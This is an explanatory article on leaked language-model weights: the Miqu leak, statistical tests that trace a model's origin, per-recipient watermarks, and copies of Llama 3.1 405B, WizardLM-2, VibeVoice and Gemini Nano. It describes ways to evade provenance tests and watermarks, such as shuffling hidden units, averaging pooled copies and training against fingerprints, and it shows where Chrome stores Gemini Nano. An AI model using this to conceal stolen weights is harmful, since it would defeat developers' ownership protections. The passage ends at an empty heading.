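Users were delighted. One, commenting under *Might consider attribution*, called it "the funniest pull request of all time". Several asked Mensch to publish the full-precision weights now that the model was out. One argued that holding them back made no sense because people had already converted Miqu to 16 bits several times, but those conversions could not restore the precision lost in compression. Another user angrily objected that Miqu was stolen and that people were demanding more even though Mistral had been generous enough to leave it up. Mistral does not appear to have published the full-precision weights.

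### Why Mistral left the files up

The Decoder reported at the time that Mistral seemed to have no plans to remove the model. The company has not explained why, so its reasons can only be inferred. Mensch's statement directly supports only one, that the model was old and therefore a smaller loss than a current one. But Miqu had scored only just below Mistral Medium on one test, and Mistral was still selling access to Medium. The leak therefore gave away something close to a product, even though Mistral Large was less than four weeks from release.

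Mistral also had a reputation to protect. Hobbyists admired the company for giving them Mistral 7B and Mixtral, and one commenter hoped it would not become another OpenAI. A takedown notice would have put Mistral in the same position as Anlatan and Meta, whose notices annoyed many of the same people and led some of them to make more copies. A joke kept the goodwill and reminded everyone who had trained the model. No document shows that Mistral reasoned this way, but this explanation fits Mensch's tone better than any other.

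Miqu's dependence on Llama 2 is a weaker reason. Meta's licence let companies modify Llama 2 and sell the result, and the companies, not Meta, owned their modifications. So using Llama 2 did not by itself prevent Mistral from objecting to the leak. The licence did require anyone who passed on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement and a notice crediting Meta, and it prohibited using Llama 2 or its output to improve unrelated models. A formal dispute might have drawn attention to whether Mistral had met those terms with its early customers. There is no evidence that it had broken them, and Mensch himself volunteered the connection to Llama 2.

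Mistral may also have thought that a takedown would be futile, though that alone doesn't explain why it did not try. When Mensch posted, at least two other accounts already had 16-bit conversions on Hugging Face, and nobody could delete the copies on private disks. Meta's experience with LLaMA had shown the same thing. But Meta and Stability AI had sent notices anyway, and Hugging Face had acted on them. Removing the main repository in its first week would have stopped many casual users from getting the model.

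The model's age and the company's reputation probably explain why Mistral didn't send a takedown notice. Mistral would have lost some goodwill by sending one, and only to protect a model it was about to surpass. It could also have dealt with the customer privately, in which case the public wouldn't know about any penalty.

Hobbyists took the lack of a takedown notice as tolerance. "Mistral has been cool about it so far," sophosympatheia wrote in the notice on Midnight Miqu. This apparent tolerance was not a licence, and Mistral could still object later. The company's later research licence applies to use of its models "regardless of the source" of the copy, but nothing links that wording to Miqu.

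### Downloads up to 2026

Miqu was still online in 2026. A copy of the original repository's discussion page from that year has instructions for running the model with software that did not exist when it leaked. But few people seem to use the original files now. Hugging Face showed 133,000 downloads a month in mid-2024. By early 2025, a listing saved in moemoe's *my-collection* showed 502. The number of likes rose only slightly, from 969 to 986.

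Hugging Face records requests for certain files, including automated and repeated ones, so these figures are not a count of people. If all 133,000 requests had been complete downloads of even the smallest file, they would have totaled 3.4 million GB in a month. The fall is still too large to dismiss. By 2025 hobbyists could legally download newer and better models of the same size, including Meta's Llama 3.

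The enlarged models also became less popular. In 2026, the compressed version of miqu-1-103b had 28 monthly downloads, and the compressed version of the first miquliz had 5. Shinoji Research's complete Senku model had 139.

Monthly downloads of Midnight Miqu v1.5 rose instead, from 5,399 in late 2024 to about 6,570 in early 2025, according to sophosympatheia's *Midnight Miqu*. By autumn 2025 Hugging Face listed 8,940. Newer models easily beat Midnight Miqu on maths and reasoning, so its users probably stayed for its writing style.

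People were also still copying Midnight Miqu. dchh88's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* reposts the complete model with sophosympatheia's warning intact. Featherless AI's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* dates that copy to 23 April 2026, more than two years after the leak. The copy had 34 monthly downloads.

In 2026 people could use Midnight Miqu without downloading it. Featherless AI offered it to customers, although the company's page repeats that the model is only suitable for personal use. Puter's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* gives programmers a few lines of code for adding the model to their apps and describes it as built from leaked Mistral weights.

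## Tests that show where a set of weights came from

When Mensch wrote that Mistral had retrained Miqu from Llama 2, outsiders had weights for both models but no sound way to compare them. A similarity score for two sets of weights is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated models would be. Four Stanford researchers supplied that baseline in February 2025 in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025). The paper tested whether pairs of models had started training from separate sets of random weights, and Miqu was one of its cases.

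A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, and the researchers call two models independent if their starting weights were unrelated. Two models can therefore be independent even if their developers used the same data or trained one on the other's answers.

### Reordering the hidden units

Most of a Llama model's weights belong to hidden units, and each layer has thousands of these units. Each unit computes one number from the layer's input, and the layer adds up the contributions of all its units. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the model computes.

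The order of a model's units comes from its random starting weights. Ordinary training methods treat units the same way regardless of position, so in a model trained from scratch each order is equally likely. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. Unit 1 of a fine-tune therefore resembles unit 1 of the original model, but unit 1 of an unrelated model is no more likely to resemble it than that model's unit 500 is.

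To test models A and B, the researchers measure how similar their weights are. They then shuffle A's hidden units at random, measure again, and repeat this T times:

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

Here k is the number of shuffled copies of A that are at least as similar to B as A is in its actual order. If the models are independent, A's actual order is one more random order, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This holds whatever B's maker did to B, so a developer can test a suspicious model without trusting its supplier.

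Suppose each model has three hidden units with two incoming weights each:

| Hidden unit | Weights in A | Weights in B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.8 | −0.2, 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4, −0.7 | 0.5, −0.7 |

With A's units in their actual order, the squared differences between the two models add up to 0.03. The five other orders give 1.61, 3.35, 5.21, 5.39 and 5.67. None is as close, so k is 0 and p is 1/6, or about 0.17. That is weak evidence, but only because three units have just six possible orders. With 99 shuffles of a real model, p can go as low as 0.01. (The algorithm printed in the paper ends by subtracting its result from 1, which would turn this minimum into 0, but the reported values fit the formula above.)

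Reaching much smaller p-values this way would take an impractical number of shuffles, so the researchers also devised a shortcut. They pair each hidden unit in a layer of A with a similar one in B, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. They then calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units, which is 1 if the order is the same and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, so even a correlation of 0.1 would give a p-value below 10⁻²⁵. Finally, they combine the p-values from all the layers using a standard formula.

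### Models with known origins

The researchers tried their tests on 21 public models with the same design as Llama 2 7B and documented origins. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The paper describes 12 of the models as fine-tunes of Llama 2, but that count apparently includes Llama 2 itself, because Llama 2 and 12 fine-tunes would form 78 related pairs, more than the total of 69.

With the shortcut, all 69 related pairs had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that a computer's standard 64-bit format can hold at full precision. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model whose weights had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third as many as Meta had used for Llama 2 itself. The p-values for unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The p-value for Llama 2 and the original LLaMA, which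 Meta trained separately, was 0.60.

To check further for false alarms, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens, the shortcut still gave no sign that the two were related.

Comparing the models' next-token probabilities was much less reliable. CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 on this measure than the original LLaMA did. A comparison of outputs can therefore easily miss a real relationship. Hobbyists had relied partly on such a comparison in January 2024, when they compared Miqu's answers with Mistral Medium's.

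### What the result proves about Miqu

Zhu and colleagues then compared Llama 2 70B with three other models of the same architecture, one of them a 16-bit conversion of Miqu:

| Model compared with Llama 2 70B | p-value |
|---|---:|
| Miqu | Below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K | 0.539 |

Before this test, the technical evidence for Miqu's descent was its dimensions and tokenizer, which a company could have copied while training a new model from scratch. The p-value rules out training from scratch. The comparison worked even though miqudev had posted only quantized files, because quantization rounds each weight slightly but doesn't reorder the hidden units.

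The researchers acknowledge that their test doesn't distinguish a fine-tune from a model that shares an ancestor with the original. The dates resolve this ambiguity for Miqu, because Meta published Llama 2 six months before Miqu appeared and there is no known earlier model from which both could have come.

The test also doesn't show who trained Miqu. A leak, a distillation of Mistral Medium, a covert release and a hoax could all have started from Llama 2, and all would have produced the same tiny p-value. The evidence that Mistral trained it is still Mensch's statement, his edit to the model card, and the similarity between Miqu's answers and Mistral Medium's. The test does confirm one detail of Mensch's account, that Miqu started from Llama 2. But hobbyists had already guessed this, so someone falsely claiming the model could have said it too.

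Comparing the suspected leak with Mistral Medium's weights would not necessarily show where it came from either. If Mistral Medium also descended from Llama 2, even an outsider's fine-tune of Llama 2 would test as related to it. Someone would have to subtract Llama 2's weights from both models' weights and check whether the remaining differences matched.

### Disguised copies

Anyone who knows about the reordering test can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units of a stolen model. The model works as well as before, but its units no longer line up with the original's. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test for models that someone may have disguised.

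In a Llama model, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up-projection. The unit multiplies their results, so anyone who moves one set to a new position must move the other there too, or the model's answers will change. The researchers run the same text through both models and pair up their hidden units twice, once by the gate results and once by the up-projection results. If one model is a copy whose units a thief has reordered, both pairings recover the reordering and therefore agree. If the models are unrelated, the pairings are arbitrary and agree only by chance.

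This paired test has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and those for all 69 related pairs were at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The researchers also tried to defeat it by replacing a whole block of hidden units in Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, with a block twice as wide that they trained from scratch to imitate the original. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers. The weakest result was about 10⁻²⁶, in a layer where the new block imitated the original poorly. A thief could replace every block at once, which the researchers did not try, but that would take more computing power and probably damage the model more.

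The paired test also works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test matched each of the smaller model's 28 layers to one of the larger model's 32. The results indicate that Meta removed layers 11, 17, 23 and 29. The same method could presumably find Miqu's repeated layers in an enlarged model such as miqu-1-103b, even if its maker had not published the recipe.

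### Detection after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging

Researchers have devised many other tests that need the weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, including the paper's own method, TrFP. The comparison used 14 original models and a pool of 56 candidates from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. This gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, or slightly fewer for PCS, which can't read one common quantized format. Each method classified a pair as related if it gave the pair a similarity score of at least 0.5.

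In separate trials, they calculated scores for models that someone had fine-tuned, pruned (cut down by removing parts), quantized or merged. The last four columns apply the same 0.5 cutoff to those scores:

| Method | Related pairs detected | False alarms | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Quantized | Merged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PCS | 91.7% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Cannot run | 3 of 3 |
| ICS | 93.9% | 0% | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
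| REEF | 100% | 100% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| CREF | 100% | 97.9% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 71.4% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| TrFP | 100% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

PCS and ICS compare the weights themselves. They never flagged an unrelated model as a copy, but they often missed real copies after pruning or long further training. ICS gave both CodeLlama and Llemma a similarity to Llama 2 below 0.02, and PCS scored them just above the cutoff. Zhu and colleagues obtained the smallest possible p-values for the same two models. Comparison with shuffled copies can evidently detect a resemblance even when the raw score looks weak.

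REEF, CREF and AttnDiff compare the numbers each model computes internally while processing the same text. They caught nearly every copy but also flagged most unrelated models, partly because their shared similarity measure gives inflated scores when there are few prompts and many numbers per prompt. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers per prompt, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. A correction reduced that to 0.001, but seven unrelated trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. Models trained on similar text seem to develop similar internal representations, whoever trains them.

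The fixed cutoff probably makes some of these methods look worse than they are. AttnDiff's scores averaged 0.988 for related pairs and 0.751 for unrelated ones, so a higher cutoff would have removed many of its false alarms.

TrFP records how much each layer changes the model's internal representation of a prompt, how that amount varies from layer to layer, and how far the representation moves in total. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change these quantities. TrFP raised no false alarms on 672 unrelated pairs, which is encouraging, but the pairs reuse the same few model families and so are much weaker evidence than 672 separate trials would be. Tang and colleagues also trained models to evade TrFP. The evasion worked on the attacker's prompts but not on the owner's secret ones, so a developer using TrFP would have to keep its prompts private.

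*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tests whether two models come from the same series even if they share no weights. The method adds up the squares of the weights in each table, layer by layer, and compares how the totals rise and fall through the two models. Across more than 110 pairs, it distinguished pairs of different-sized models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, from unrelated pairs better than earlier methods did. A test like this might eventually provide evidence of who trained a model. It would probably help less with Miqu, because a model that started from Llama 2 may keep much of Llama 2's pattern.

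Testing whether one set of weights derives from another requires the original weights as a reference. A developer can compare a suspicious file with its own private model, but outsiders usually can't. For the supposed Anthropic checkpoint of November 2026, outsiders first had to check whether the weights had been trained at all.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

If someone runs a leaked model as a paid service, the developer can send it questions but can't inspect its weights. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this situation, called TCF, in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*. The developer takes a multiple-choice question that its own model answers with, say, B, and searches for text that makes the model answer D when added before the question. Models derived from the developer's model tend to switch to D as well,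 while unrelated models usually don't. The test uses 20 such questions and counts how often the suspect model gives the chosen answer.

The researchers report their results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over four original models, TCF reached 0.986, compared with 0.913, 0.888 and 0.793 for three earlier methods. A developer would still have to choose a cutoff, so these figures are not detection rates. A low cutoff catches more copies but leads to more false accusations. For Llama 3 8B, the average derivative gave the chosen answer to about nine of the 20 questions and the average unrelated model to about six. With a gap that small, any cutoff is likely to misclassify some models.

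TCF's AUC stayed at 1 when the researchers merged Qwen3 1.7B Base with Qwen3 1.7B in various proportions. This was an easy case, because the second model is a further-trained version of the first. When they queried the original Llama 3 8B through a commercial service, it gave the chosen answer only 29% of the time, compared with at most 12% for the three unrelated models in the trial.

Developers can get a clearer signal by planting a fingerprint before they release a model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, trained models to build the conclusions of their mathematical or medical answers on a few secret patterns of meaning. One pattern might link a calculation to its result in a particular way, whatever the wording. The developer asks 100 ordinary questions and claims the model if more than 22 answers fit the patterns. Up to about 3% of an unmarked model's answers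 fit, and the researchers chose the cutoff to keep false alarms below 1 in 1,000. They detected the fingerprint in all 57 combinations of model and condition (including fine-tuning, pruning and quantization) and found no false positives. But they tested only three small models, of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also reports that planted fingerprints survived quantization and that most survived further training on two public datasets. Training aimed at a known fingerprint is more effective at removing it. When Wu and colleagues gave an attacker half of TCF's secret questions, the attacker could train the model to stop giving the chosen answers to those questions. The other half still worked to some extent.

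Tests based on answers also can't settle whether someone copied a file, because distillation can produce matching answers too. Distillation is the main innocent explanation for Miqu's resemblance to Mistral Medium. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 7B model on 2,472 answers from Mistral 7B, and its AUC on Mistral 7B's fingerprint questions rose from 0.31 to 0.88. A company worried about imitators may welcome that result, but the Llama model had none of Mistral 7B's weights, and Zhu and colleagues' tests would treat the two as independent.

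### A different mark for each recipient

These tests can show that a leaked model came from a particular developer, but they can't identify who leaked it if every recipient got the same file. To trace the leak, the developer has to put a different hidden watermark in each copy and record who got which one.

*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) describes a way to mark each copy of a model without changing its answers. The developer reorders or rescales the weights differently in each copy. Eight hidden units can be ordered in 40,320 ways, enough to give that many recipients a distinct copy. A leaker who shuffled the units would destroy the mark made by their order, but marks made by other harmless changes to the weights would remain.

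*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as reasons for such marks. Its system gives each recipient a code of 16 symbols with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The developer trains 64 small additions to the weights, one for each value in each position, much like the additions that Shinoji Research trained for Senku. To make a new copy, the developer merges the 16 additions for the recipient's code into the model, without further training.

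The code affects which of the model's experts the router picks for each token. On ordinary prompts, the router's choices stay mostly the same, but a secret string at the start of a prompt makes it pick particular experts, which reveal one symbol of the code. With access to the weights, the researchers identified the right recipient every time in groups of 100 to 10,000. From text answers alone, they recovered 234 of 240 complete codes.

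The marked models kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, although DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%. The method would not have worked on LLaMA or Miqu, because neither is a mixture-of-experts model.

Meta could have put a mark identifying the recipient in each copy of LLaMA's weights. Such a mark would have been part of the model itself, unlike the signed URL, which the leaker could have deleted along with the download script.

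### Mistral's watermark

Almost nothing is known about the mark in Miqu. In his post, as VentureBeat quoted it, Mensch did not explain how Mistral had marked the model or whether each customer's copy was different. He blamed a customer's employee within days of the upload, which would fit a mark unique to that customer. But Mistral had given the model to only a few customers, and if just one of them had the quantized version, the company could have identified the source without a watermark.

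The tiny p-value from the independence test rules out that Mistral marked Miqu by thoroughly shuffling its hidden units, because they would then no longer have matched Llama 2's order. Mistral could still have marked it by moving a few units, rescaling some weights, slightly changing their values, or training the model to respond to a secret prompt.

On the page for Mensch's edit, *Might consider attribution*, a user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantizing the model. An unsourced reply suggested that Mistral had supplied the quantized version itself. If so, Mistral could have chosen a watermark that survives quantization, or added one after quantizing.

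### How marks weaken

Quantization can erase a small change to a single weight. With a scale of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.27 are both stored as 3, so a mark that adds 0.01 to the first one disappears. But adding 0.01 to a weight of 0.245 changes its stored value from 2 to 3. On average, a change of 0.01 moves one weight in ten to the next whole number. If the developer adds 0.01 to 10,000 secretly chosen weights, about 1,000 of them move by a full step of 0.1, and the average change is still about 0.01. The rounding errors largely cancel out over so many weights, so a developer that has kept the original can still find the mark. Rounding does not affect marks that depend on the order of the hidden units.

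Further training also changes the weights in ways the developer can't predict. A mark spread over many weights is more likely to survive than one confined to a few, but heavy training may still make it undetectable. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes marks for tracing individual users but leaves better resistance to fine-tuning and pruning for future work.

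Recipients who pool their copies are a more serious threat because they can compare the files and see where the marks differ. If one copy has 0.01 added to a weight and another has 0.01 subtracted from the same weight, averaging them removes both marks. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that many participants train together, found that giving each copy its own mark was not enough to trace leakers who averaged their copies. Averaging copies whose hidden units are in different orders would ruin the model, but the leakers could first line the units up by pairing similar ones, as Zhu and colleagues do.

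Longer codes make averaging less effective. Suppose 10,000 recipients have random codes of the length that Liu and colleagues use, and that an averaged copy reveals every symbol its makers had in each position. The developer then looks for recipients whose whole code could have contributed to it. Some innocent recipients will fit by chance:

| Copies averaged | Innocent recipients who fit, on average |
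|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 23 |

With 32 symbols instead of 16, the figure for four copies falls from 23 to about 0.05. Liu and colleagues choose codes designed to resist such groups up to a certain size, which depends on the length of the code and the number of recipients. The calculation is also optimistic, because averaging weakens each mark and makes some symbols harder to read. The Miqu leaker seems to have had access to only one customer's copy, which would have ruled out averaging.

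## Early, withdrawn and on-device releases copied in 2024 and 2025

Marking each recipient's copy differently doesn't help a developer that has put the same file online for everyone. In 2024 and 2025, hobbyists got hold of several models at or near their official release. Someone posted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a day before its release. Users kept copies of two models that Microsoft published and then withdrew, and others copied Google's Gemini Nano from the folder where Chrome had installed it. OpenAI exposed repositories for its gpt-oss models early, but there is no good evidence that outsiders got the weights.

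### Llama 3.1 405B

Ten days before this model's release, the *lmg news archive*, a log of events for 4chan's Local Models General thread, listed the date as 23 July 2024. On 22 July the archive recorded that "llamanon" had leaked the base model, which Meta had trained only to continue text, and it linked to a torrent file. The person who posted the LLaMA torrent in 2023 had used the same name, but 4chan users can type any name, so this may have been someone else paying tribute.

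The model also appeared in a Hugging Face repository, according to GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, which put "accidentally" in quotation marks. The repository was gone by the time Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) covered the story. Neither article names the account that hosted it. An employee or partner may have made the repository public too soon, or someone with early access may have leaked the model deliberately. Wallstreetcn's article also suggests that Meta leaked the model on purpose, as it supposedly had in 2023. That is unlikely, because Meta spent March 2023 trying to get copies of LLaMA taken down.

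AINews' *Llama 3.1 leaks* (2024) reported on 22 July that the model card and benchmark scores were also circulating. According to Wallstreetcn, some people believed the leak because the scores came from a GitHub page belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. That was a good reason to trust the scores, but not to trust a torrent from someone else.

The size of the download is better evidence. Wallstreetcn reports 763.84 "G" and GenAI360 reports almost 820 GB, which agree if the first figure is in gibibytes (about 1.07 GB each). At two bytes per weight, 820 GB is about 410 billion weights, more than the 405.9 billion in Meta's finished model.

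The difference probably comes from the way Meta split the model among processors. *Meta has released and open-sourced Llama 3.1 in three different sizes*, a post that reproduces Meta's release notes, describes a version that runs on two servers, with each layer divided 16 ways. Every layer has two tables, called keys and values, that help the model look up earlier tokens. These tables have only eight parts each, so 16 processors need two copies of every part. With the dimensions Meta published on release, the second copies add:

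126 layers × 2 tables × 16,384 × 1,024 = 4.2 billion weights

That brings the total to 410.08 billion weights, or 763.84 gibibytes, which matches the reported size to the second decimal place. To match that size, a hoaxer working on 22 July would have needed to know the model's exact dimensions and how Meta had split it. But the size doesn't prove that the weights worked. People could have settled the question the next day by comparing the torrent with Meta's official files. Nobody seems to have published a detailed account of such a comparison, or of running the leaked copy before the release.

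Few people could have run it. The 16-bit model needed two servers, each with eight of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 processors, or 640 GB of graphics memory. Willison (2024) noted in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that Meta also made an 8-bit version that fits on one such server. At 5 bits, the weights alone would still need eleven 24 GB graphics cards. The most practical home computer was an Apple M2 Ultra with 192 GB of memory, and nisten offered a specially compressed version for it in *Custom quantizations of the base Meta-Llama-3.1-405B*. Its memory can hold only about 4 bits per weight, before allowing for the conversation and the operating system.

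At the 14 MB per second that Wallstreetcn reported, the download would also have taken about 16 hours, so many people who started on 22 July can't have finished long before the official release. Meta does not appear to have commented on the leak. It published the model on schedule, under a licence that let recipients copy and modify it, and the early torrent lost most of its value.

### The gpt-oss repositories

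The early exposure of OpenAI's models in the summer of 2025 revealed even less. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes screenshots of Hugging Face repositories called yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b and yofo-wildflower/gpt-oss-20b. The repositories had disappeared by then, but the accounts that had held them had OpenAI employees as members. People inferred from the names that OpenAI was about to release two open-weight models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and it did so on 5 August.

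Some technical details of the larger model also leaked, and OpenAI later used them in a demonstration on its launch page, *Introducing gpt-oss*. In the demonstration, a user tells the model that details about it have leaked and asks how many experts it has in each layer. The model searches the web repeatedly until it finds an article that describes it as "super sparse", with 36 layers and 128 experts.

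Those numbers were right, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirmed. They are the sort of figures that a developer puts in a model's configuration file, a short text file that programs read before they load the weights. Such a file can reveal a lot about a model. In gpt-oss-120b, each expert consists of three tables' worth of weights, each 2,880 by 2,880, so the experts contain:

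36 layers × 128 experts × 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 = 114.7 billion weights

The expert weights make up nearly all of the model's 116.8 billion parameters. The router picks four of the 128 experts in each layer for each token, so only about 3.6 billion of the expert weights are used at a time. An outsider with these dimensions could therefore estimate how much memory the model would need and roughly how fast it would run, but they wouldn't have a working model, because the configuration doesn't contain the trained values.

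No public evidence shows that the weights were in these repositories while outsiders could see them, or that anyone downloaded the weights, so the exposure counts as a leak of plans and specifications rather than of a model.

### Two models that Microsoft withdrew

Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024. The largest version was a fine-tune of Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral had released the week before. Within hours, Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face. The researchers apologised the next day in an X post quoted by Android Authority, saying they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing because they hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process.

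According to reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. The board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. Nobody had run this test on WizardLM-2, so Microsoft withdrew it.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites. Microsoft declined to comment. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had also put WizardLM-2 online and kept offering it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI published its own results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, but a company that wants customers to use a model is a poor substitute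 for an independent reviewer. The researchers had promised to finish Microsoft's test quickly, but Microsoft does not appear to have released the model again, so people who want it still rely on the copies.

After the episode, hobbyists began using WizardLM's name as a verb. An entry in the *lmg news archive* dated 4 September 2025 reads "VibeVoice got WizardLM'd". On 25 August, Microsoft had released VibeVoice, which turns text into speech and can produce long conversations between several speakers. In a notice dated 5 September, Microsoft (2025) wrote that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that the company had removed the text-to-speech code. The notice gives no example of the misuse, though impersonation is an obvious possibility with realistic speech.

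Sources disagree by a day about when Microsoft removed VibeVoice. *vibevoice-models*, a page that collects copies of the VibeVoice family, dates a user's re-upload of the largest model to 4 September, "one day before Microsoft's pull", but hobbyists were already reporting the removal on the 4th. Microsoft probably took the repository down by then and restored it the next day with the notice but without the code.

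Microsoft withdrew only part of the release. *vibevoice-models* still lists Microsoft's page as the source of its 1.5-billion-parameter version, but its 7B version comes from the user's re-upload. A later conversion by Bezzam, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, makes the 7B model work with Hugging Face's Transformers library. In December 2025 Microsoft released another speech model in the same family, with 0.5 billion parameters.

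*vibevoice-models* describes three Microsoft safeguards as "baked into the released weights", which means the copies would have kept them. These are a spoken disclaimer that AI generated the audio, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests for detecting abuse. The log can't be part of the weights, because weights are only numbers and can't record what someone does on a private computer or send it to Microsoft. A model could learn to add a disclaimer or watermark to its output, but if the accompanying code adds them, a user can delete those lines.

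### What the licence allows

Microsoft released VibeVoice under the permissive MIT licence and later deleted the files. The licence has no clause for cancelling permission already given, so people with a copy could continue to share it. Lawyers have debated whether a developer can ever revoke a free licence that isn't explicitly irrevocable, but Microsoft does not appear to have tried.

The legal position of WizardLM-2 is slightly less clear. Reposted copies list the Apache 2.0 licence, which expressly grants irrevocable copyright permission. Mistral used the same licence for Mixtral 8x22B. The label on a reposted copy is weaker evidence than Microsoft's original page, though it fits the way the researchers published the model. Microsoft might also argue that the researchers had no authority to license the model because they skipped a required approval, but that argument would be hard to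 make against people who downloaded it from an official account in good faith.

Miqu's users had no comparable permission, regardless of the licence an uploader attached to a copy. The Llama 3.1 405B torrent was unauthorised when it appeared on 22 July, but from 23 July anyone could get the same model by accepting Meta's licence.

A permissive licence settles only whether people may copy and use the work. Someone who uses VibeVoice to impersonate a relative and ask for money is still committing fraud, and a hosting site can still remove the model under its own rules. A developer that regrets a permissive release can ask the site to remove the model, but can't easily claim that the uploader infringed its copyright.

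### Extracting Gemini Nano from Chrome

Gemini Nano is a small language model that Chrome runs on the user's computer for features such as scam detection and proofreading. Google sends the weights to users, so people could copy them without Google exposing them by mistake. In 2024 people found the model in Canary, Chrome's experimental version. The page *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* gives its location on a Windows computer as an ordinary user folder containing a file called weights.bin.

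The file in oongaboongahacker's *Gemini-Nano* is 1.78 GB. Google had described the larger of its first two Nano models as having 3.25 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. For that many parameters, 1.78 GB is 4.4 bits per weight, which leaves reasonable room for scales and other data.

People could run the file without breaking any encryption, by loading it in MediaPipe, a free Google toolkit, with a short web page as the interface. In *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, wave-on-discord first took it for a base model, then noticed that it had some training in following instructions, and wondered what the separate adapter was for. It was probably for specialising the main model, since Google's *Model management in Chrome* describes small sets of additional weights that do this for some features, including proofreading. Someone who copied only weights.bin would get the general model but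 not those specialised versions.

Hobbyists also wanted to run Gemini Nano outside Google's software. *Gemini Nano Safetensors* describes converting the model to a format that Hugging Face's tools commonly use. The conversion took about 7 hours and 20 minutes on a computer with 32 GB of memory, but it didn't supply the code needed to run the model. MediaPipe already had that code, but anyone who wanted to use other software had to work out the architecture and write it themselves.

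Chrome now distributes the same file to far more people. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (May 2026) reported that Chrome downloaded the several-gigabyte file to desktop computers by default. Users objected to the unexplained download, and Google said it was adding an easy way to delete the file. Chrome also replaces the model when Google updates it.

Google lets users store the weights on their own computers, but that doesn't give them permission to publish the file. The Hugging Face copies are therefore legally closer to Miqu than to VibeVoice, even though nobody had to break into anything to make them. Google does not appear to have publicly demanded their removal.

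### What encryption can and cannot prevent

If Google encrypted weights.bin, someone who stole the disk, or another app that could read Chrome's folder, would need the key to use the file. Google could also give each device a different key, so that an encrypted file copied from one computer would not open on another. These measures would stop most people who now need only a file path to get a usable copy.

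Encryption would not stop a determined computer owner from copying the weights once Chrome had decrypted them. The developer can keep the key on a server and send it only to devices that pass a security check, but the decrypted weights still end up on the device. A model that must work offline also needs the key to be available without a connection.

Some processors offer more protection through an isolated area that the main operating system can't read, where a developer can decrypt and run a small model. This works best on a phone whose maker controls both the hardware and the software. A desktop browser has to run on many different processors and graphics cards, most of which give it no protected area for a model of several gigabytes.

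Obfuscation makes the file harder to understand. A developer can invent a file format, remove the layer names, or store the tables in a scrambled order. But the app must contain the instructions for undoing this, and a patient person can study them. Obfuscation mainly slows down the first person to do so, who can then post an ordinary file for everybody else.

### How long the files were available

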